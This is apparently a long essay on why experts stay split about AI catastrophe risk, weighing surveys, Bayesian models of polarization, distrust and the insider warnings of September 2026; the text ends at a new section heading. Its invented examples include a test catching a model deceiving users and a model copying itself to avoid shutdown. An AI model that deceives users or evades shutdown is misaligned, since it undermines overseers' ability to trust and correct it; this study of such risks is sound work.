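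Under Aumann's theorem, people who meet all the conditions agree. The camps did not agree, so at least one condition failed, but the theorem does not show which one or on whose side. The camps could have ended up just as far apart if one had reasoned perfectly and the other had ignored good evidence.

The camps' failure to agree doesn't show that either reasoned badly. Ignoring evidence would be a fault, but people can also disagree because they start from different reasonable priors or doubt the judgment of someone whose record they can't check, and neither of these is a fault. At most one camp's estimate can be accurate, but an inaccurate estimate can still come from good reasoning.

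### Evidence of less rational causes

The tournament participants who worried most about AI also tended to worry about nuclear weapons and biological threats. Temperament might explain this, but so might community ties or knowing more about how all these dangers could unfold.

Group loyalty is another possible reason for failing to agree. It might explain why both sides in the collaboration cared most about whether people like themselves would change their minds, but trust might explain this too. Researchers could separate the two by showing participants the same argument with different names attached, but the collaboration didn't test this.

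There is even less direct evidence of motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them. Both camps have interests at stake, but that does not prove that either is biased, and the concerned participants who became less worried did so against their own interests.

The best evidence on how exposure to one side affects people comes from the Harvard event in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is by Greg Kestin, who moderated it, and Nate Soares, who was the speaker and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then raised objections and questions for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered anonymous surveys both before and after. Their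 mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
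| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The expert result rests on two people, so it shows very little. Good reasoning would produce the rest of the pattern, since an argument should move people more if they haven't heard it before. But the same pattern would appear if newcomers tended to believe whoever had just spoken to them. The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour.

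As with the cruxes, ideal reasoners can't expect a talk to make them more worried. The audience knew from the title roughly what Soares would argue, so a predictable rise in worry would suggest bad reasoning. But everyone heard the same talk, so a rise might only mean that it was better than they expected. A series of events with speakers from both camps would be more informative. If newcomers reliably moved toward whichever speaker they heard, the order in which people heard the arguments would be affecting what they believed.

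The effect on newcomers might not last. Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave much the same estimates as people who had heard only a little. If the arguments permanently added 12 points, the first group should have started higher. People in that group may also have heard good replies to the arguments, or the first impression may wear off. Everyone had chosen to come, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Some people may have felt pressure to give higher estimates after the talk.

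### Agreement without good reasoning

If the camps had converged, that would not have proved that they had reasoned well either. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives an example with two coins. Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and estimate the chance that the results match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once and have nothing more to learn from each other's credences. Yet they could settle the question by showing each other the coins. Aaronson mentions a simpler case, in which two people ignore all their evidence and both say 1/2, so they agree before the conversation begins.

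Groups can also agree by copying. Aumann thought that reconciling probabilities by the Delphi method, which the MIT study used, made sense if people were in effect exchanging information. But a panelist who sees the others' answers may move toward the middle to avoid standing out, which narrows the range of answers without anyone learning anything about AI. The tournament's reciprocal scoring creates a similar risk, because it rewards people for predicting what others will say. If the skeptics and the concerned group had all ended the collaboration at 5%, an outsider would still have needed to know what changed their minds before putting much trust in that number.

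## How sound reasoning can leave two lasting camps

People can reason well and still disagree, but that doesn't explain why they would form two camps. Their estimates of the risk could just as easily be spread across the whole range from 0 to 100%. We should therefore check whether AI experts really form two camps before asking what might divide them.

### Whether expert opinion has two humps

If they are, a chart of their credences should have two humps, one near zero and one much higher, with few people in between. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the detailed results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. They asked about 2,700 researchers to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad (human extinction, for example). The shares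 they report imply roughly this distribution for the worst outcome:

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 42% |
| 5% to under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to under 25% | 28% |
| 25% or more | 10% |

The third row looks like a second hump only because it covers a wider range. The share of researchers per percentage point falls steadily, from about 8% below the 5% mark to about 0.1% above the 25% mark, so the answers form one hump near zero with a long tail. Rows this wide could hide a small second hump, and they can't show whether the people under 5% are split, say between 1% and one in a million. But the answers from AI experts in the 2022 tournament, which cover that range in more detail, don't form two humps either. Apart from two outliers, the 29 experts' answers were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

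Many researchers also fall partly into both camps. Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

A chart of opinions can easily have two humps because of who was included. A chart that combined the AI researchers with the much more worried audience at the Harvard event would have two. So would a chart of the 2023 collaboration, which recruited from the two extremes. That chart would show nothing about how expert opinion is distributed, just as measuring only jockeys and basketball players would show nothing about how human height is distributed.

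Field describes two groups of experts. One sees AI as a "controllable tool". Its members tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other sees AI as an "uncontrollable agent" and expects advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. But Field found these groups by looking at which beliefs go together, and included correlations as low as 0.25. Beliefs could correlate this way even if experts were spread along a range of views rather than split into two distinct groups.

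The average answers to the three "tool" statements were all close to the middle of the five-point scale. The experts could have been either divided or undecided, but their other answers show a lot of overlap. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both.

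Some well-known opinions also fit neither camp. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a middle position, common among economists, that both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth are hugely exaggerated.

Public argument looks much more divided than the surveys do. Koçak and colleagues found 209 conclusions about existential risk in the podcast interviews they analysed, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and only 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% of the pairs about AI's effect on jobs. But a guest making an argument has to conclude something. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% could sound optimistic in one interview, when explaining why disaster is unlikely, and pessimistic in another, when explaining why a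 5% risk is far too high to accept.

So expert credences vary widely, and the two camps are groups of people toward the ends of the range. This doesn't explain why people with different credences keep them after hearing each other's arguments, or why their beliefs on different questions tend to go together.

### When one finding moves people apart

Psychologists call it belief polarization when two people with opposing beliefs see the same evidence and both become more confident. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) argues that this can happen through sound reasoning, though many have called it irrational. In its example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Without any mistake in reasoning, the one who believes Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the better player, and the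 one who believes Smith is playing black concludes that Jones is.

They also worked out when this can happen. Suppose two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has, and a cholesterol test comes back high. If the result depends only on the disease, and the doctors agree about how, they assign the result the same likelihood ratio and must both shift toward the same diagnosis, however far apart they started. But if the patient's blood sugar also affects what the result means, and the doctors have different expectations about the patient's blood sugar, the same result can make each more confident in their own diagnosis.

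Whether safety oversight works could play the part of blood sugar in the argument about AI. Suppose a laboratory's test catches a model deceiving its users. If oversight is sound, catching deception is partly a sign that the tests are doing their job, and a catastrophe would more likely come from something they missed. If oversight is unsound, a catch suggests that deception is common. An optimist and a pessimist might then agree on all of these invented probabilities:

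| | Chance of a catch if catastrophe is coming | Chance of a catch if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight is sound | 20% | 40% |
| Oversight is unsound | 90% | 30% |

The pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that oversight is sound at only 10%. (To keep the sums short, the example treats these as independent, although sound oversight should really make catastrophe less likely.) For the pessimist, the probabilities of a catch are:

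if catastrophe is coming: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83

if it is not: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.31

The likelihood ratio is 0.83 / 0.31, or about 2.7, so the pessimist's credence rises from 20% to about 40%. The optimist starts at 1% and is 90% confident in oversight:

if catastrophe is coming: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

if it is not: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.39

That ratio is about 0.7, and the optimist's credence falls from 1% to about 0.7%. With these numbers, a catch raises the credence of anyone who gives sound oversight less than a 75% chance and lowers the credence of anyone who gives it more. The pessimist's odds were about 25 times the optimist's before the test and are about 96 times as high afterwards. Their estimates of the chance that oversight is sound also move apart, to about 9% for the pessimist and 92% for the optimist, so the next catch would divide them slightly more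 than this one did.

In *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), Jern, Chang and Kemp ran simulations and found that such divergence was fairly common in the kinds of model they considered. But beliefs can also converge in the same models, so the models don't imply that two camps will always move apart.

AI forecasters show signs of such background beliefs. In the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to step in before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who expects governments to step in might find a small disaster almost reassuring. Participants in the 2023 collaboration were divided in a similar way over very fast economic growth.

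In the podcast study, Koçak and colleagues compared the guests' premises with their root disagreements. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, while forecasts and causal claims made up a larger share of the root disagreements than of the premises. So the guests mostly accepted each other's facts and disagreed about what leads to what, as we would expect from the model.

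Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute over existential risk as design versus emergence. A common optimistic argument was that people design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave living things. The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence could emerge with goals that have no place for humans. Someone who sees AI as designed could treat a deceptive model as a fault to repair, while someone who expects goals to emerge could treat it as an early sign of such goals. But the study doesn't show that guests update this way, because it compares arguments made at one time, not reactions to new evidence.

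Big developments sometimes shift everyone's views in the same direction. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Impact isn't the same as danger, but this is what one would expect if both groups agreed about what recent progress meant. In the 2023 collaboration, the two sides hardly changed their views. Different background beliefs therefore better explain why shared evidence fails to bring the camps together than why the gap between them might grow.

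### What people examine and what they remember

Unlike the optimist and the pessimist in the example, real people choose which evidence to examine most closely. In 2008 the philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that this can widen their disagreement without making either side unreasonable. People tend to accept evidence that fits their views and look for flaws in evidence that doesn't. A pessimist who reads one alarming study and one reassuring study might examine the reassuring one closely and discover that its test was too easy. An optimist might find an equally serious flaw in the alarming one. Both flaws are real, and it would be odd to ask either reader to disregard what they found.

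But readers who know they have checked only one of two studies should suspect that the other has flaws too. And if a pessimist looks hard for a flaw in the reassuring study and finds none, the study should become more convincing. Selective scrutiny therefore shouldn't reliably move a careful person in one direction.

The AI surveys don't measure how selectively people criticize arguments. When Field asked respondents what they found implausible in the passage they had read, one objected that extending Moore's law in the same way would eventually give transistors smaller than physics allows. That may be a fair criticism, but none of the passages argued that AI is safe, so nobody can tell whether the respondent would have judged a reassuring forecast as strictly.

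Limited memory can have a similar effect. In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer and co-authors modelled people who share reasons but can remember only so many, and found that a group can split when its members forget in a way that keeps their views coherent. Suppose there are three reasons to expect catastrophe, with strengths 5, 3 and 2, and three equally strong reasons not to. Everybody hears all six but remembers only four. If a worried person forgets the two weakest reasons against catastrophe, the rest add up to 5 + 3 + 2 − 5, or 5 points in favour of it. A calm person who does the same to the other side ends up 5 points against. If both had forgotten the weakest reason on each side, they would have agreed that the reasons were evenly balanced.

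The debate about AI has more arguments than anyone can keep in mind. Koçak and colleagues counted 70 different causal stories about existential risk in the podcasts alone. But in the 2023 collaboration, both sides could mostly state each other's best arguments, so forgetting can explain only a little of the gap between them.

### Evidence that is hard to interpret

None of these accounts easily explains people who can predict that they will change their minds. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Cohen had no opinion about a disputed distinction in the philosophy of language, but most Oxford students accepted it and most Harvard students didn't. Once he chose Oxford, he could predict that he would become more confident in the distinction. Someone choosing between an AI safety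 fellowship and a job building AI products could probably make a similar prediction about their p(doom).

Standard probability theory rules out predictable polarization, by the same averaging rule that applies to cruxes. In the deception test, for example, the pessimist falls to about 6% and the optimist rises to about 1.2% if the test catches nothing, so neither can expect in advance to move in a particular direction. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* therefore argues that a rational explanation of predictable polarization has to go beyond the standard models.

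Dorst's alternative begins with word puzzles. You see a few letters and some blanks, and have to decide whether any word fits. If you find one, you know the answer. If you don't, you may have missed one, so you are unsure how strong your evidence is that no word fits.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that half of the puzzles have a solution and that you find half of those solutions. On the standard account, your confidence that a solution exists should rise from 50% to 100% if you find one, which happens a quarter of the time, and fall to 33% if you don't:

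0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33% = 50%

Dorst thinks that after a failure you may reasonably stay closer to 50%, because you can't tell how you ought to respond. If you stop at 47%, the average is higher than where you started:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 47% = 60%

At the start, you would give about even odds that more than half of a hundred such puzzles have solutions. After trying them all, you would be almost certain of it. Yet each attempt makes you more accurate, on average, than if you hadn't tried.

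*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard rule, which looks right in this example. Someone who knows they miss half the solutions should lower their estimate to 33%. Dorst would reply that people often don't know such things about themselves, and that the standard models wrongly assume a rational person can never doubt their own rationality. That reply is more convincing for AI than for puzzles, because nobody knows how often they overlook a real route to catastrophe.

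People who spend years looking for ways AI could escape control will occasionally find one that convinces them, while a failed search may only reflect a lack of imagination. By Dorst's reasoning, they should gradually become more worried, and people who look for holes in the arguments for such scenarios should gradually become calmer. Grace and colleagues note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates of it. But those researchers may have thought more about it because they were already worried, and the survey's medians showed no such pattern. Dorst also reports an experiment supporting the effect, but it involved searching one's mind for a word, which is a very different task from forecasting events over a century.

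### Distrust

People can also keep disagreeing because they distrust each other's evidence. *Scientific Polarization* (2017), by the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, models scientists who run tests and share honest, unbiased results, but who trust a colleague's results less the further that colleague's opinion is from their own. The simulated scientists can end up permanently divided, even though the evidence that would settle the matter is available to all of them.

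A little distrust goes a long way. Take the invented report that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down, with its likelihood ratio of 50% / 5%, or 10. That ratio assumes trust in the testers. Another reader thinks there is an even chance that the testers are unreliable, in which case they are 50% likely to publish such a report whatever the truth. For that reader, the ratio is:

0.5 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

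If the reader thinks the testers are 90% likely to be unreliable, it drops to about 1.1, and the report is nearly worthless.

Distrust can even make honest reasoners shift their beliefs in opposite directions. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't, and both groups became more confident in what they already believed. Jern and colleagues show that this could have been reasonable if each group thought that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most researchers were on the other side. Each group would then expect studies to contradict its view, and would give more weight to one that supported it.

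Of all these models, distrust fits the AI data best. Most of the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, for example, would have ignored a change of mind by leading alignment researchers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. (They may have been thinking of the general public and not of worried colleagues.)

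Distrust could also explain why beliefs come in bundles. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to people who have opinions on several questions and trust those who agree with them on most. Factions then form that share a whole set of beliefs, even when the questions are unrelated. Field's clusters fit this pattern, as does the tendency of tournament participants who worried about AI to worry about nuclear weapons and pandemics. But the beliefs in Field's clusters are also logically connected. If you think AI will have no goals of its own, you have good reason to think you can turn it off, regardless of whom you trust.

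Whether the distrust is reasonable depends on where it comes from. The simulated scientists are wrong to distrust one another, because all their results are sound. A record of failed predictions is a better reason to distrust alignment researchers than the mere fact that they are worried.

### How much shared evidence agreement would take

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that sounds more hopeful. If two people agree about which things are impossible and keep receiving the same evidence, their predictions about the future will almost certainly merge in the end. But the theorem sets no deadline, and the two may move apart first. Suppose that the median skeptic and the median concerned participant receive a series of alarming findings, and agree that each is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming:

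| Findings so far | Skeptic | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points |
| 5 | 3.7% | 89% | 85 points |
| 10 | 55% | 99.6% | 44 points |
| 15 | 97.5% | 99.99% | 2.5 points |

Reassuring findings would bring the two participants' probabilities together faster. After five findings, each half as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the concerned participant would be below 1%, though their odds would still be about 208 times the skeptic's. Either way, the two have to agree on what the findings mean, and the deception test shows that they could easily disagree.

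The philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have shown that without the theorem's other condition, two ideal reasoners may move apart even with an endless stream of shared evidence. A few participants in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly 0. They may have been rounding, but if they meant it, no evidence could change their minds, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

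### Whether the explanation is the real one

The main objection to all these models is that they show only how reasonable people could stay divided, not that this is what happened. Dorst concedes in an essay for Phenomenal World that it can't establish that people's actual reasoning habits are rational. You can make nearly any reaction look sensible if you can freely choose the person's background beliefs.

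Background beliefs can justify nearly any reaction to a test, but they can't justify becoming more worried if it catches deception and also more worried if it doesn't. Researchers could therefore ask people before a test what each result would mean to them and how sound they think oversight is, then check whether their later reactions match. *Rational Irrationality* takes a similar approach to beliefs about climate change, fitting models like those of Jern and colleagues to experimental data to identify what contributes to polarization. A good fit still wouldn't explain where the background beliefs came from. For example, an optimist who trusts oversight because their salary depends on it could update perfectly on every test result.

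The objection succeeds for the AI camps. There is some evidence of differing background beliefs and of distrust, but none that people have good reasons for either. There is much less evidence for the other models. It would be a mistake to assume that both camps are being reasonable just because they could be.

Someone who suspects that one of these processes shaped their own view has to decide whether to adjust it. Dorst points out that you can't coherently believe something and also believe that it is irrational for you to believe it, and hopes that a rational explanation will let people admit how predictable their opinions were without giving them up. But a reasonable process can still lead to a false belief. The puzzle solver took a hundred sensible steps and ended up almost certain of something that may well be wrong. A solver who learned how many solutions they usually miss could correct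 for it. People may know which way their work or friends have pushed their views on AI but not how far, which makes it hard to know how much to correct.

The remedy depends on the process. A person who has checked only unwelcome studies can check a few welcome ones just as carefully, and a person who relies on memory can keep a written list of the best reasons on both sides. Someone who distrusts the other camp can ask whether they would still distrust it if they knew its members' records and methods but not their conclusions.

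When a disagreement comes from background beliefs, it makes more sense to argue about those than about the latest result. If the optimist and the pessimist in the deception example had first looked into oversight together and agreed on a 50% chance that it is sound, the catch would have raised both their credences, the optimist's from 1% to about 1.6% and the pessimist's from 20% to about 28%. They would still be far apart, but they would agree that the catch was bad news.

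## Weighing evidence and expertise that cannot be shared

Two people can examine a laboratory's oversight together only if both have access to it. An employee may know how well the oversight works but have signed a contract that forbids them to say. Other reasons for belief stay private because nobody can put them into words.

Confidentiality is the simplest obstacle. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it had held back a model more powerful than the one it had just launched. Staff who had used that model knew something about AI progress that outsiders didn't. Private facts can also be reassuring, since an engineer might know that a much-feared new system had disappointed its makers.

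People with trained judgment often can't share it, even when they would be happy to. A researcher who has watched hundreds of models in training may sense that one is behaving oddly before they can say why. A superforecaster who has seen hundreds of dramatic predictions fail may have a similar feel for how rarely such predictions come true.

How convincing an argument feels is also hard to share. Two people can know the same facts and agree on what an argument says, yet one finds the conclusion almost obvious and the other finds it far-fetched. It seems clear to some pessimists that people would lose a contest with something far more intelligent, and just as clear to some optimists that a chain of reasoning that ends with everyone dead must contain a mistake.

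People who find an argument convincing can't share that feeling the way a company can publish a confidential fact. Outsiders also can't test the feeling against results, the way they can test trained judgment without understanding how it works. People can only report that the argument strikes them as right, and philosophers disagree about how much weight such a report deserves.

### Whether a private insight can justify disagreement

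In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, van Inwagen asks how philosophers can keep opinions that their most able colleagues reject. He believes that we could not have free will if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything we do. David Lewis, a philosopher van Inwagen greatly admired, understood every argument for this and still disagreed. Van Inwagen's best guess is that he has some insight that Lewis lacked and that he can't communicate. He suspects the same about his political beliefs.

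Van Inwagen holds this view only tentatively. He is surer that something must justify such beliefs, because otherwise hardly anyone could hold an opinion on a disputed question in philosophy or politics. That worry has less force when beliefs come in degrees. A pessimist who lowers their estimated chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% because able people disagree still has an opinion, and 10% is still quite alarming.

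The blog post *Reasonable Disagreement* offers a further argument on van Inwagen's behalf: philosophers disagree about many important questions, and the reasons they can communicate don't adequately explain this, so some of their reasons must be incommunicable. The AI dispute doesn't support the second premise, since different priors and distrust could explain much of the disagreement without any private insight. And if some people do have such an insight, the argument doesn't show which camp they are in.

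In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman replies to views like van Inwagen's with an example. You and a colleague, both honest and with equally good eyesight, are looking out of a window. You seem to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and your colleague sees nobody there. Feldman thinks you should both suspend judgment once you have told each other what you see. Something odd has happened to one of you, and you have no reason to think it happened to your colleague. Your experience is evidence, but Feldman says that "evidence of evidence is evidence", so your knowledge that your colleague had an equally good experience pointing the other way also counts.

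This is easy to express in odds. Suppose that an argument for AI catastrophe would strike people like you as compelling 60% of the time if it were sound and 30% of the time if it were not. It strikes you as compelling, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.3, or 2. It leaves an equally able friend cold, which gives a ratio of 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. If the two reactions are independent, together they give:

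2 × 0.57 ≈ 1.14

Your friend's reaction has cancelled nearly all of the support that yours provided. (The figures are invented.)

Feldman's reply depends on the two sides having comparable evidence, which they often don't when some facts are confidential. In another of his examples, Early and Late both hear a six o'clock forecast of rain. Early goes to bed, but Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of dry weather. Late has no reason to move toward Early's opinion, because Late knows everything Early knows and more. Even if Late had promised to keep the new forecast secret and said only "I've heard something later and I no longer expect rain", Early should become much less confident of rain.

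A researcher who has seen an alarming test of an unreleased model could be in Late's position when arguing with an outsider. But when researchers from different laboratories argue, each may have seen something the other hasn't. Feldman compares this to two detectives who hold equally strong evidence against different suspects. Once each learns that the other has such evidence, neither can reasonably keep believing their own suspect is guilty just because they found the evidence against that suspect first.

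Wedgwood (2010), in *The moral evil demons*, defends a special trust in one's own moral intuitions. According to *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, which argues against him, Wedgwood thinks you can base a belief directly on your own present intuition but not on anyone else's. You can only believe that the other person has an intuition, and you would need some reason to think their intuitions are reliable before relying on it. Wedgwood doesn't have to claim that your intuitions are better, because the difference is in how you can use them.

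"Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters" replies that this would also let you ignore your own earlier intuitions. Someone might read a moral puzzle and feel sure that an action is permissible, then go out for a cigarette, reread the puzzle and feel sure the action is wrong. They surely shouldn't side with the second reaction just because they are having it now. If a past intuition counts as much as a present one, it is hard to explain why another person's should count for nothing.

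Wedgwood has a good counterexample. If you learned that you would one day admire the police for torturing suspects, you would conclude that your moral sense was going to deteriorate rather than doubt your present view. The justification is that you know a lot about your present state of mind and can rule out some sources of error in it, but you don't know what will happen to you later. A safety researcher who expected two years in a product team to make them an optimist could reason similarly. They might suspect that the salary would bias them. But an optimist could say much the same about two years among worried colleagues, so both would need evidence about which setting distorts judgment more.

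On AI, Feldman is a better guide than Wedgwood to how much weight to give the feeling that an argument is compelling. Wedgwood's argument is about morality, where it's hard to see how anyone could check an intuition independently. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question of fact, and a feeling about a question of fact deserves weight only to the extent that such feelings tend to be right. If someone finds the argument for catastrophe compelling on Monday and silly on Friday, the Friday reaction deserves no extra weight for being more recent. Nor does their reaction deserve more weight than other people's just because it is their own.

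### What the insiders said in September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 came from people who had seen things the public hadn't. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on the initial training of models, said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the part of his post where he says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

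Colleagues confirmed much of this. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts by nine people in the industry. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Later that month, in a video for the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.

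All this is good evidence of what these people believe, but it contains much less about their reasons. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a danger, and quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg's observation that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company. A confidentiality agreement could explain some of that. But Coxon told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he worried that it would have to cut corners later. He had also been there for only four months.

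The insiders' fears are mostly about systems that don't exist yet. According to TechSpot, Hubinger rated the risk from current models as low but worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI starts improving itself. Coxon told CNN much the same. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that today's systems can't make humanity lose control, according to Axios. Insiders can see how fast AI is advancing and how ready their company is, but like everyone else, they have never observed a superintelligence misbehaving.

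Hubinger's most useful statement may have been that there was no plan. Outsiders could previously have hoped that Anthropic had an unpublished solution to the alignment problem. As head of its alignment science team, Hubinger would almost certainly know of one, and he had little to gain by denying it. Listeners can therefore learn a confidential fact, or at least the absence of one, from his statement without seeing any documents.

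Paul Christiano's warning is valuable for a different reason. It reflects a change of mind, which is more informative than a repeated opinion because it suggests that something new happened. He had long expected progress to be gradual and manageable, but he wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the same week he gave the warning, so he had probably not yet learned much from either. Most of the progress that changed his mind may well have been public.

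### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose that insiders would issue a warning like this with a probability of 0.8 if the danger is high, meaning that AI is on course to cause a catastrophe, and 0.4 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2. A listener who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99:

new odds = 2 × 1/99 = 2/99, or about 2%

A listener who starts at 20% goes to about 33%. Neither should ignore the warning, but it can't turn an optimist into a pessimist.

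The result depends mainly on the 0.4. With 0.1, the likelihood ratio would be 8 and the optimist would reach about 7.5%. With 0.7, the optimist would barely move. The right figure is probably not very low, since the leading laboratories employ many people who took up AI safety because they were already worried. Warnings have also been frequent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier ones since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over safety. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Given this history, another warning was likely whether or not the danger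 had grown.

The people who agreed with Coxon add some evidence, since a few could have contradicted him and didn't, but far less than the same number of independent warnings would. Most were responding to one post within a few days, and many had worked together and read the same arguments. Listeners therefore shouldn't double the odds for each supporter. Five independent warnings of this strength would multiply the odds by 32 and take the optimist from 1% to 24%. Listeners can also count the same opinion twice. Anyone who had allowed for the high estimates that AI safety leaders give in surveys had already taken most of the September warnings into account.

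The size of a post's audience adds no evidence that its claims are true. Coxon's post drew many times more views than Leike's very similar 2024 post, which had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg connects this to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. True and false claims can both spread this way.

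Many critics suspected marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. That doesn't fit Coxon, who resigned two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares (he still had shares in OpenAI). Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, said he would give up his Anthropic shares for a 1% better chance of surviving. These facts make it very likely that the fear is sincere. Since that makes one reason for a false alarm less likely, it would lower the 0.4 in the example, but only a little because sincere people also raise false alarms.

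### Insiders who are not alarmed, and insiders who say nothing

Some people with inside access are calm about AI catastrophe, including Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for years. An OpenAI employee wrote in a public discussion that dangerous superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity, but called the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades tiny. The employee's reasons were much the same as those of skeptics outside the laboratories, and none depended on secret knowledge. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, said publicly that he shared the general worry but didn't know what probability to give extinction.

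According to TechSpot, Coxon explained his colleagues' calm by saying that many people at OpenAI have not internalised the stakes. They may equally have considered the arguments and rejected them. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior staff are generally more concerned, as we would expect if greater access to private facts caused alarm. But this is one employee's impression, and people who joined a safety-minded company early enough to become senior may have been more worried from the start.

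Newport represents computer scientists with no ties to the laboratories. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the real danger comes from a narrow class of systems that run for days without supervision, have hacking tools and lack the usual safeguards. He thinks their abilities are too uneven for them to become superintelligent on their own, and that companies could simply stop building them. As far as anyone can tell, the insiders' case rests mostly on public arguments, which Newport can assess as well as they can. His lack of access would be a serious handicap if their case rested on secret results.

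Most employees of AI companies have said nothing publicly either way, so the number of public warnings is a poor guide to how many employees are alarmed. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 researchers issue warnings. If one in 20 alarmed researchers is willing to speak out, 400 (40%) are alarmed, but if half are willing, only 40 (4%) are.

Frightened employees have many reasons to keep quiet, such as shares, contracts and friendships at work. Staff interviewed by Palisade Research said the laboratories celebrated people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Calm employees have little reason to post either, since they have nothing alarming to report. An outsider would learn far more from an anonymous survey of everyone at a laboratory than from counting posts on either side.

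Silence is more informative when it comes from someone who normally speaks. Imagine a laboratory that publishes 90% of its reassuring safety tests and 30% of its alarming ones. If it is known to have run a test and no result appears, the likelihood ratio in favour of an alarming result is:

0.7 / 0.1 = 7

That is a much stronger signal than one employee's silence, although a delay or a plan to publish later would weaken it.

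### Whether anyone can have a trained sense of catastrophe

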